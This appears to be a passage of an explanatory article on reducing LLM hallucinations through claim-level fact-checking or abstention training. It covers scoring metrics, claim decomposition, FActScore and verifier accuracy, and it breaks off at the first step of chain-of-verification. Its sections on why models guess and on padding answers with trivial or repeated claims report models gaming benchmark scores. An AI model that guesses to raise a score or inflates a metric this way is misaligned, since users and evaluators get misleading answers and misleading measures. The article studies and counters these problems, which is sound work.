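# Checking an answer claim by claim, or training a model to abstain

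## What the two approaches do and how their results are scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. Better models and access to web search have made hallucinations rarer, but some questions have no answer that anyone could look up, and a model that answers everything will get those wrong. Developers have two further remedies. They can use a pipeline that splits the model's answer into small statements and verifies each one. Or they can train the model to abstain, which means saying "I don't know" to all or part of a question when its answer would probably be wrong.

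Both approaches are easiest to see with a short factual question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. The question has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

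A longer answer can mix true and false claims. Suppose a model writes a biography of a little-known chemist that contains 30 claims, 24 of them true and six false.

### Three procedures that look alike

Verification works on text that already exists. The first step, decomposition, splits the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information that can be true or false by itself ("she studied in Leeds", "she retired in 1987"). A verifier, often another language model with access to documents, then judges whether each claim has support. The birthday answer is already a single claim, so the result depends only on the lookup. For the biography, the verifier returns 30 verdicts, some of which will be wrong. Suppose it rejects four of the six false claims and two of the 24 true ones. The two false claims it accepts are misses, and the two true claims it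 rejects are false alarms. If the pipeline deletes every rejected claim, 22 true claims and two false ones remain. This lowers the false share from 20% to about 8% but also removes two true claims.

An external selector, by contrast, usually treats the answer as one object. A confidence estimator scores the finished answer, and the selector releases the answer only if the score clears a threshold. Otherwise the user sees "I don't know". The score might come from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, or from asking the model whether its answer is correct. This method suits the birthday but is too coarse for the biography, because the selector must release or withhold all thirty claims together. If each claim had a 98% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all thirty were true would be 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 55%. A selector that requires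 75% confidence in a wholly correct text would therefore withhold the biography. Each claim would have to be about 99% certain for the selector to release it all.

Abstention training changes the model's weights so that the model itself answers or declines, without a separate component. For instance, the training can reward correct answers, penalize wrong ones and score "I don't know" somewhere between. Asked for a date, the trained model gives one or declines to. Asked for the biography, it could refuse outright, or leave out the doubtful claims and write the rest. Which it learns depends on how the trainer scores long answers. In their formal framework, Kalai and colleagues count any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though they grant that it would be natural to consider degrees of error for a biography. The biography that the verifier cleaned up above is still an error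 by the strict count, but it has improved a good deal when scored by its share of supported claims, the kind of score that the FActScore metric made popular.

The procedures are easy to confuse because their parts are interchangeable. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had a model answer each question twice, asked the same model whether the two answers agreed, and released one only if they did. This is an external selector, though it resembles fact-checking. The check consults no evidence about the claim, and a model that makes the same mistake twice will pass. Verdicts on individual claims can also be used in a selector's score or as the reward in training. One can tell the procedures apart by whether they judge a single claim or a whole answer, and whether they change the model's weights.

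### Why models guess

A model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text, will likely get some dates wrong, because no pattern lets it infer a birthday it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for such arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model whose probabilities match the data should get roughly 20% or more of birthday facts wrong. This explains the errors, but not why later training, which could teach the model to decline to answer, so often fails to do so.

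Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how they are graded. Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday therefore has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. If two models have identical knowledge, the one that always guesses will score higher than the one that declines when unsure. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the rubric of the tenth, WildBench, may rate it below a passable answer with factual errors. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by these scores, so they end up choosing models that guess.

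In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, had the higher accuracy, with 20.6% of its answers right against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and declined 2.6%, while GPT-5-mini was wrong on 20.8% and declined 63.2%. The older model's lead came from guessing. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

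The incentive to guess is simple arithmetic, but it is harder to show that benchmarks caused models to guess. The more direct cause may be the reward used in training. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, point out that reinforcement learning on checkable answers commonly gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model is trained directly on the scale that benchmarks use. They also tested whether instructions could stop models from guessing. They gave 11 frontier models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, and told them that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%.

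Kalai and colleagues got a milder result in February 2026 when they tested four frontier models on SimpleQA's more obscure facts. The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four would have scored higher by never answering. The two experiments differ on whether models respond to the stakes, perhaps because they used different questions and models, but both show that stating the stakes in the prompt is not enough.

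### Coverage, risk and utility

Coverage is the share of questions that receive an answer. Risk is the share of given answers that are wrong. For N questions with C correct answers and E errors,

coverage = (C + E) / N  and  risk = E / (C + E).

On SimpleQA, o4-mini had a coverage of 97.4% and a risk of about 79%, while GPT-5-mini had a coverage of 36.8% and a risk of about 57%. Even GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, was wrong in more than half of the answers it gave, which is hard to see from the headline comparison of its 20.8% errors with o4-mini's 76.8%.

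The agreement check described above lowered risk but also lowered coverage. The published scores for Google's Gemini 3 Pro imply that the model alone was right on 71% of questions and wrong on 28%, while with the check it was right on 61% and wrong on 9%. Coverage therefore fell from 99% to 70%, and risk from about 28% to about 13%. A leaderboard that reports only accuracy would show the ten-point loss but not the reduction in risk.

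Whether that loss was worthwhile depends on how bad a wrong answer is, which utility represents with a penalty, λ. A correct answer scores +1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0, and utility is the average score per question, (C − λE) / N. With λ = 1, turning on the check raises Gemini 3 Pro's utility from 0.43 to 0.52. GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini (−0.05 against −0.56), but both score below the 0 that a system would get by always abstaining.

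### The threshold rule

The same scale tells a system when to answer. Let p be the probability that its answer is right. Answering has an expected score of

p − λ(1 − p) = p(1 + λ) − λ,

and abstaining has a score of 0. Answering is therefore better exactly when

p > λ / (1 + λ).

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3, and the 2026 version has the correct figure.) TruthRL, a method of abstention training, gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

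The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow published the optimum version for pattern recognition in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives the general form, in which the costs of rejecting, being right and being wrong are w_r, w_c and w_e. The threshold depends on the ratio (w_r − w_c) / (w_e − w_c), which is the largest chance of error worth accepting. With costs of 0, −1 and λ, the ratio is 1 / (1 + λ), which is the rule above stated as a maximum chance of error.

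Papers on abstention use several scales that look different and are not. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, pay 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The expected score of answering is then p(1 − τ) − τ(1 − p), which simplifies to p − τ, so τ is itself the threshold. Dividing all three payments by 1 − τ turns them into 1, −τ/(1 − τ) and 0, and hence λ = τ/(1 − τ). For τ = 0.85 that is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. Kalai and colleagues prefer a version that gives credit for abstaining in place of a penalty for errors, on the ground that people find it easier to understand. At a threshold of 85% the three scales look like this:

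| Scale | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty λ | 1 | −5.67 | 0 |
| Threshold τ | 0.15 | −0.85 | 0 |
| Credit for abstaining | 1 | 0 | 0.85 |

Every row recommends the same decision for every question. The τ scale has one extra convenience, an identity that Terven and colleagues give:

utility = coverage × (1 − risk − τ).

A system scores above zero only if the accuracy of the answers it gives exceeds the threshold. Answering more questions raises the score in that case and lowers it otherwise.

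All this assumes that the true p is known, but a real system has only an estimate. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when confidence scores come from data and are inexact. The rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. For example, if a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Suppose an estimator outputs 0.9 for a group of answers of which only 70% are right. With λ at 5.67, the selector releases them all because 0.9 exceeds the threshold of 0.85, and each answer loses about one point on average (0.7 − 5.67 × 0.3).

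Calibration is necessary here but not sufficient. If a model gets 40% of questions right, an estimator that always outputs 0.4 is perfectly calibrated over that set but useless for choosing among the answers. A good selector also needs scores that tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

### Why one number misleads

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) compares two hypothetical models. The first answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. The second answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Over 10,000 questions, the first model gives 500 answers, of which five are wrong, and the second gives 8,000, of which 800 are wrong. Measured over all questions, the first model has a lower error rate (0.05% against 8%), but the second has higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%).

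The two measures give different winners because accuracy counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, while the error rate over all questions counts it as a right one. The error rate is particularly easy to game. Withholding half of the bold model's answers at random halves its error rate to 4%, even though its risk is still 10% and its decisions are no better.

Stating the penalty at least makes explicit how heavily a wrong answer counts. With λ = 1, the bold model scores 64 points per hundred questions and the cautious one 4.9. With λ = 9, the bold model scores zero, because its 90% accuracy is exactly at the break-even threshold, and the cautious one scores 4.5. The cautious model scores higher once the penalty exceeds about 8.4.

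Published rankings of current models have the same problem. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues, is a test of factual recall whose net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts refusals as zero, so λ = 1. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on it in September 2026, the model got 67.2% right, against 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. But Fable 5.1 also gave more wrong answers, about 24% against 22% by the reported rates, and the two models tied on net score. With a penalty of 3, Fable 5 would score higher, and both models would score below zero.

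The name of a metric can also be misleading. In the standings of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), launched in October 2026, "hallucination rate" means wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67, which implies that about 12% of its responses were wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore near 57%, while its risk is about 13%, leaving partial answers aside. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A model can have a low hallucination rate whether it knows a lot or very little, provided it declines to answer often enough.

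Even with an agreed penalty, utility ranks whole systems, so it combines how many questions a model can answer correctly with how well it selects which ones to answer. Zhang and colleagues' bold model might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only the 5% of answers in which it had the highest confidence. Its accuracy, error rate and utility don't rule this out, and only comparing the two models at the same coverage would settle it.

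## Splitting an answer into claims

A pipeline that checks an answer claim by claim must first split the answer into a list of claims. Suppose the chemist's biography contains these three sentences: "Edith Marlow was an English chemist who studied in Leeds. She joined a dye works in Huddersfield in 1951, developed a blue pigment there and retired in 1987. Her patience in the laboratory inspired everyone who knew her."

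Most pipelines have a language model split the answer, using written instructions and a few worked examples. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, set four conditions for a good atomic claim: it states one fact that can't be divided further without losing meaning, it means the same as the original text, it is worth checking, and a reader can judge it without the surrounding sentences. Requiring claims to be checkable excludes many sentences. Their annotators sorted 2,907 sentences from Chinese answers to open-ended questions and found 2,484 facts, 258 opinions and 64 instructions. The rest were mostly rhetorical questions and linking sentences.

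### From sentences to claims

The model first breaks each sentence into short statements. It then rewrites each statement to stand alone, because the verifier will usually see it without the others. In "She retired in 1987", for example, it replaces "She" with the person's name. Next, it drops statements that no source could confirm or refute, such as the remark about Marlow's patience. Finally, it removes duplicates and any claim that another claim implies.

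| First split | Rewritten to stand alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Edith Marlow was English | No change | Keep |
| Edith Marlow was a chemist | No change | Keep |
| She studied in Leeds | Edith Marlow studied in Leeds | Keep |
| She joined a dye works | Edith Marlow joined a dye works | Drop: the next claim implies it |
| She joined it in 1951 | Edith Marlow joined a dye works in 1951 | Keep |
| It was in Huddersfield | The dye works that employed Edith Marlow was in Huddersfield | Keep |
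| She developed a blue pigment there | Edith Marlow developed a blue pigment at the dye works that employed her | Keep |
| She retired in 1987 | Edith Marlow retired in 1987 | Keep |
| Her patience inspired everyone | Edith Marlow's patience inspired everyone who knew her | Drop: opinion |

The order of the steps varies between systems. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that first decides whether a sentence contains anything checkable, then rewrites the whole sentence to stand alone, and only then splits it. Just before splitting, the model lists the relations that the split must preserve, such as cause, time, negation and attribution. Without that step, "A colleague said that Marlow discovered the dye" could lose its attribution and become "Marlow discovered the dye".

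### FActScore

FActScore turns such a list into a number. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, define it for a model M and a knowledge source C, such as Wikipedia. If A_y is the list of atomic claims in an answer y, the answer's score is

f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every claim a in A_y.

The bracket equals 1 if C supports the claim and 0 if it does not, so f(y) is the share of claims with support. The model's score is the average over the prompts x that it answers:

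FActScore(M) = E[ f(M_x) | M responds to x ].

If Marlow really joined the dye works in 1952, and the other six claims are correct and appear in the source, the answer scores 6/7, or 86%.

The definition assumes that nobody would dispute whether C supports a given claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of information in C neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions. When two annotators disagreed about a claim, though, the claim was open to debate about 70% of the time. For example, one answer called Gerhard Fischer an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia page also describes him as one, but according to the text, Alexander Graham Bell made an earlier version of the metal detector for which Fischer is known. Weighting every claim equally is hardly realistic either, since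 a biographer would consider it worse to get Marlow's profession wrong than the year she retired.

In a 2023 study, now old, Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the claims against Wikipedia. The average biography contained 26 claims from InstructGPT, 35 from ChatGPT and 41 from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. A unit smaller than the sentence seemed necessary because 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported claims. The average share of claims that were supported was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. ChatGPT's share was about 80% for the best-known people and 16% for the most obscure.

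Newer models do better, but how much better depends on the test. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on the same 183 people and found support for 90% to 95% of its claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested it on a different list of 500 people and found support for 79%. Part of the gap probably comes from the evidence used to check the claims. Zhao and colleagues ran a Google search for any claim that Wikipedia did not support, while Bouchard and colleagues used only the person's Wikipedia article, so a true claim that the article left out counted as unsupported.

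FActScore measures precision, the share of a model's claims that have support, but not recall, how much of the relevant information the model included. Min and colleagues give the example of an accurate biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. A model can therefore raise its score by writing less. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for longer biographies, the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Their experiments suggest that the model used up its most reliable knowledge first.

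FActScore also leaves abstentions out of its average. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies and InstructGPT 0.5%. Counting each refusal as a zero would lower ChatGPT's score from 58.3% to 50.0%, and InstructGPT's only from 42.5% to 42.3%. FActScore is closer to a measure of risk than of utility, so it should be reported with coverage. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims along with the score.

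### What later designs changed

FActScore's splitter breaks up an answer sentence by sentence and does not rewrite the claims afterwards. It can therefore produce claims such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", an example from Zhao and colleagues. If a verifier can't identify the film, it may reject a true claim, or accept a false one that happens to be true of another film.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), published in 2024, keeps FActScore's splitting prompt and adds two steps. A model rewrites each claim to be self-contained, so that "the film" becomes *The Devil's Advocate*, and then discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. The relevance check made sense for the systems of 2023. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained off-topic sentences, often because the system had copied search results. One biography of a John Estes described the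 actor William Estes instead. Zhao and colleagues left the check out of their own pipeline. They saw no completely irrelevant statements in answers from current models, and they cite earlier research that found that the check removed relevant claims.

VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. The model reads each sentence together with the three before it and the one after. Magomere and colleagues tried the FActScore and VeriScore prompts on the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. It extracted an average of 11.1 claims from a single ChatGPT sentence with FActScore's prompt and 2.9 with VeriScore's.

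*FaStFact* (2025) extracts claims from a larger chunk of the answer at a time, which takes fewer calls to the model. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, August 2026) often avoids splitting. It keeps each checkable sentence whole and extracts pairs of entities linked by a fact in the sentence. In the second sentence about Marlow, the pairs might be Marlow and the dye works, the dye works and Huddersfield, Marlow and 1951, Marlow and the pigment, and Marlow and 1987.

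The pairs form a graph that roughly shows how complicated the sentence is. If the graph is in one piece and no two entities are more than three links apart, the verifier checks the whole sentence at once. Huddersfield and 1987 are exactly three links apart (through the dye works and Marlow), so this sentence would stay whole. For a more complicated sentence, the verifier checks the pairs one at a time, with the full sentence as context. The system writes new, smaller claims only when the evidence leaves a pair undecided. This is meant to avoid the errors that splitting introduces and to limit detailed checking to sentences that need it.

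Wang and colleagues ran the four designs on the same 380 answers, which averaged 465 words. SAFE checked 94 claims per answer. The other three designs allow a choice of underlying model. With GPT-4o-mini, VeriScore checked 34 claims per answer, FaStFact checked 17, and ElementCheck checked about 18 sentences.

A short list of claims may be efficient or incomplete. Across all their test sets, Wang and colleagues could trace a verdict to 96% of the checkable sentences with SAFE, 81% with ElementCheck, 74% with VeriScore and 44% with FaStFact. They matched claims to sentences by similarity of meaning, so they may have missed some heavily rewritten claims. FaStFact's figure varied widely with the model that ran it, and reached 85% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

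### Too coarse, too fine, or not what the answer said

If a claim is too coarse, the verifier can miss a false detail among true ones. DyDecomp, a 2025 system, uses the verifier's confidence to learn when to split text. It divided long answers from Microsoft Copilot into fewer than two pieces on average. In tests by Magomere and colleagues, it correctly passed 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. They suggest that a search on such a large piece of text is unlikely to find evidence against one detail in it.

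Answers can also be split too finely. Some of the resulting claims merely waste effort, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date", which Magomere and colleagues found among FActScore's output. Others become harder to check. Bouchard and colleagues tested a method that turns each claim into a question, asks the model that question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a warning. The method fails on "Katherine Ryan was an actor". A model can correctly answer "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" with comedian, writer, presenter, actress or singer, so its answers may differ even though none is wrong. The question "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" reveals the expected answer. The original sentence listed all five professions and could have been turned into a good question.

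The size of the claims changes the score even when the text stays the same. With the wrong year for the dye works, the biography of Marlow scores 86% by its seven claims but 50% by its two factual sentences. Real answers show a similar gap. Bouchard and colleagues graded GPT-4o's biographies both ways and found that 79% of claims had support, but only 53% of sentences. (They left subjective claims out of the first figure but kept subjective sentences in the second, so the size of the unit may not explain the whole gap.)

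Uneven splitting can also inflate an answer's score. In an example from Min and colleagues, a model wrote that Ylona Garcia had appeared in three television programmes, and Wikipedia supported only one of them. Splitting the sentence produced eight claims, four of which had support, so it scored 50%. One supported claim was that she had appeared in *ASAP*, but two others were merely that *ASAP* is a TV show and what the letters stand for. Scores from different splitters are therefore not directly comparable.

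The splitting model may also alter a fact. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, gives the hypothetical example of a biography with the wrong date of birth for the actor Lanny Flaherty. The splitter might replace it with the correct date, 18 December 1949, and the verifier would then accept a claim that is not in the answer. This is worse than an ordinary miss because even a perfect verifier could not catch the error.

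### Padding the list

Since every claim counts equally, a model can raise its score with statements that are true of almost anyone. Adding that Edith Marlow was a person, that she existed and that she was once a child would raise the biography's score from 6/7 to 9/10. Repeating that she was a chemist would have the same effect.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed that filling biographies with obvious or repeated facts can greatly raise their FActScore. They trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, to write such biographies. Mistral-7B's score rose from 54.0% for its ordinary biographies to 83.0% with obvious facts and 78.0% with repeated ones. GPT-2 reached 82.2% with obvious facts. Training a model to maximize the score, as some researchers have done, risks rewarding this kind of writing.

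Their remedy, Core, sits between the splitter and the verifier and selects which claims count. Let x_i be 1 if Core keeps claim i and 0 if it does not, and let w_i be the claim's weight. Core then solves

maximize Σ w_i x_i, subject to x_i + x_j ≤ 1 whenever claim i implies claim j or the reverse.

The constraint eliminates repetition by keeping only one of any two claims that say the same thing. A second constraint guards against bad splits by requiring a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from their source sentences.

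The weights deal with triviality. Core starts from a set H of statements that hold for nearly any subject, such as "Marlow is a person" and "Marlow exists", and a small model estimates how probable each claim is given H. The weight is

w(c) = −log P(c | H).

If "Marlow was a human being" has a probability of 0.99, its weight is 0.01. If "Marlow retired in 1987" has a probability of 0.02, its weight is 3.9. A trivial claim with a tiny positive weight could still be included if it didn't conflict with anything else, so in their experiments Jiang and colleagues also excluded any claim that H already implies.

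The weights also stop a model from hedging by listing every possibility. If a model claims that a coin landed heads and tails, that it landed heads, and that it landed tails, Core keeps only the combined claim. That claim is the least probable of the three and is false, so the score is zero. Without Core, the model would get credit for whichever side came up.

With Core, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 49.6%, its obvious ones 36.2% and its repetitive ones 21.9%. Core lowered the score of GPT-2's obvious biographies from 82.2% to 0.7%. It can also lower the scores of ordinary text. When Jiang and colleagues used SAFE to score ordinary answers to medical questions, adding Core reduced the score from 83.4% to 71.3%. The claims Core selects also depend on the small models that judge implication and probability, and Jiang and colleagues do not guarantee that it resists every attempt to inflate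 a score.

### What audits of splitters find

Splitters produce repeated claims even when the answer contains no repetition. In 2023, human experts revising InstructGPT's splits for Min and colleagues merged claims in 34% of cases and divided them further in 18%, so InstructGPT split too finely more often than too coarsely.

Magomere and colleagues compared four splitters on 25 answers. Three members of the team judged the claims without knowing which splitter had produced them. FActScore's prompt covered the content of the sentences as fully as the best of the others, but it scored close to zero for uniqueness because its claims overlapped heavily. The team's own splitter, a trained 8-billion-parameter model, did better on most criteria than a 405-billion-parameter model that was only prompted.

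The most reassuring figures come from Bouchard and colleagues' audit of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of the researchers read 410 claims that the model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer. Another 13 (3.2%) did not make sense alone, usually because they used "he" or "it" instead of a name. The model also missed three claims. At the 3.2% rate, a 30-claim biography would contain about one claim that the verifier could not interpret without context.

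But the audit covered only 15 answers, 12 of them about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains with long Wikipedia articles. It also did not count overlapping or trivial claims, so it does not contradict the poor result for FActScore's prompt. Together, the two audits suggest that a current model with good instructions rarely invents or omits a claim, but that the instructions strongly affect how finely it splits an answer and how often it repeats a claim.

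Reading claims by hand is slow, so Huang proposes three automatic measures. Completeness is the probability that the claims together imply the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original implies. To measure overlap, a model groups claims that imply one another and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ P log P, where P is each group's share of the claims. Seven distinct claims score log 7, or about 1.95, and seven paraphrases of one fact score 0. A splitter that returns the original text unsplit scores high on completeness and correctness but zero on entropy.

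These measures are only as good as the model that judges implication. Huang's model was right 99% of the time on test data built in the same way as its training data. On SNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs written by people, it scored 83%, while existing models reached about 95%.

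## Checking a single claim

After an answer is split into claims, the verifier judges them one at a time. To check "Edith Marlow joined a dye works in 1951", it can search for documents about her. It can also use the model that wrote the biography as its source, by asking again when she joined, comparing several biographies from the same model, or reading the model's internal activations. These model-based checks work even when no document covers the subject, but they mostly measure the model's confidence, which can be high even when a claim is false.

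### Searching for evidence

A search-based verifier first turns the claim into a query. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from language models' answers to Japanese questions. For each claim, a model wrote a keyword query specific enough to distinguish the subject from others with similar names. From the top 30 search results, the team kept up to ten pages that came from a fixed list of accountable sources, such as government departments and newspapers. They excluded two fact-checking sites because an article there might give away the verdict.

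The verifier then reads the evidence and decides whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), a test on scientific claims, the verifier gets the five most relevant sentences. The prompt tells it to ignore outside knowledge and pay attention to numbers, units and qualifiers such as "approximately". Many claims also need a date. "Alice is the CEO of Company X" may be true in January and false in June, so Niwa and colleagues recorded the date to which each human verdict applies.

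If the answer cites a source, the verifier can skip the search, but it has to check the citation. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) separately checks whether the link opens, whether the page is relevant, and whether it supports the claim. In one example, a calculus textbook is cited for the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum. The page covers Taylor series but defines them as infinite sums, so the citation passes the relevance check but fails the support check.

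### How often verifiers are right

The usual test of the judging step is LLM-AggreFact, a set of 29,320 claims with human verdicts. It supplies the document for each claim, so it doesn't test retrieval. Its score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing scores 50%.

The best systems score just under 80%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reported 79.5% in November 2026, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard. The system questions up to three models from different providers and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. Hobbs and Hinson sell the system, but they released its verdicts so that others can recompute the score.

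Two verifiers with similar scores can make quite different errors. Hobbs and Hinson also measured one of their three models alone, which they call Reader A. Applied to the chemist's biography from earlier, with 24 true claims and six false ones, their average rates would give these results:

| | GauntletScore | Reader A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims accepted | 81.9% | 89.1% |
| Unsupported claims rejected | 77.2% | 66.6% |
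| False alarms among 24 true claims | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Misses among 6 false claims | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| False share of the remaining text | 6.5% | 8.6% |

GauntletScore leaves fewer false claims, but nearly half of the claims it rejects are true. That share rises as the writing model improves. If only one of the 30 claims were false, GauntletScore would reject about five true claims and catch the false one about three times in four, so roughly seven in eight rejected claims would be true. A pipeline that deletes every rejected claim could then do more harm than good.

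The averages also hide large differences between kinds of text. On summaries of news articles, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and Reader A caught 21. The errors that only GauntletScore caught were mostly single wrong details in otherwise accurate summaries, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, the leading systems score only about 60%. Some apparent errors in such tests are faults in the tests themselves. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) corrected wrong labels in verification benchmarks and set aside ambiguous items. On the cleaned data, a small specialized verifier still did much worse than larger models on claims that require several steps of reasoning.

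Verifiers also do worse on the claims that matter most, those that directly answer the user's question. Niwa and colleagues found that all six models they tested were 4 to 12 percentage points less accurate on these claims than on supplementary ones, though the gap was statistically significant for only three models.

### Finding the right passage

In practice, a verifier has to find evidence before it can judge a claim. Niwa and colleagues measured how much this affects performance by giving six models the same claims with different amounts of help. They used macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and weights the three verdicts equally. The models scored between 0.44 and 0.60 with no evidence, and between 0.69 and 0.77 when given the exact passage on which the human verdict was based.

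When the models instead had to find that passage among excerpts from up to ten pages, their scores varied more widely, from 0.46 to 0.71. Two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, still scored about 0.70. The weakest open model scored 0.46, hardly better than its 0.44 with no evidence.

This search was easy because the right passage was always there. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) tested whole pipelines that had to find their own evidence. Replacing the retrieved evidence with passages chosen by human annotators raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. On climate claims from social media, Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, was less accurate with retrieved passages than with the claim alone. This may be partly because the wording of those claims hinted at the verdict, but irrelevant passages can also mislead a verifier. *CAAFC* (2026)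 found that a 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as models several times larger when all used Google results, and concluded that the quality and date of the evidence matter more than the verifier's size.

A pipeline can limit the damage by searching only when necessary. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts with a given document. A small verifier estimates the probability that the document supports each claim. The pipeline treats a claim as supported at 0.80 or above and as refuted at 0.25 or below. Only a claim in between triggers a web search, which is restricted to sources such as PubMed and the World Health Organization. If the new evidence conflicts with the original document, the system abstains. On 300 biomedical claims, the full pipeline reached a balanced accuracy of 69%, compared with 61% for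 the small verifier alone.

### When the source is silent

The search often finds relevant pages that neither support nor contradict the claim. In the Japanese benchmark, annotators had pages to read for all but two of the 1,913 claims, but still found too little information to judge 29% of them.

Claims become harder to check as their subjects become more obscure. For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links that the model put in each article. In a random sample of claims, evidence supported 68.4%, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled. The unsettled share rose from 4% one link away from Bush to 43% six links away, while the contradicted share stayed at 2% or below.

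A two-way verifier must either accept or reject those unsettled claims. GPT-5-mini's articles are 68% accurate if it rejects them and 99% accurate if it accepts them, but neither figure measures how many claims are true. FActScore rejects them, which is one reason its scores fall so steeply for little-known people. Support scores can also blur the distinction between contradicted and unsettled claims. A probability of 0.1 that a document supports a claim may mean that the document contradicts the claim or that it doesn't address it, yet Vinod and Erk's pipeline treats both as refutation.

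Finding nothing in a search counts more heavily against a claim if the sources would probably have mentioned it were it true. Suppose two claims about Marlow each have an 80% chance of being true before the search, and that a search for a false claim always finds nothing. Her retirement year would be missing from the sources 90% of the time even if it were right, so finding nothing lowers its probability only to 78% (0.72 / 0.92). A Nobel Prize would be missing perhaps 1% of the time, so finding nothing lowers that claim's probability to about 4% (0.008 / 0.208).

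Searching beyond Wikipedia can also help. For GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of a computational linguistics society, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims and had no information on the other six. A curated set of other websites supported five of those six.

### Chain-of-verification

Chain-of-verification uses no documents. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2024), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, have one model do everything in four steps:

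1. The model drafts an answer.
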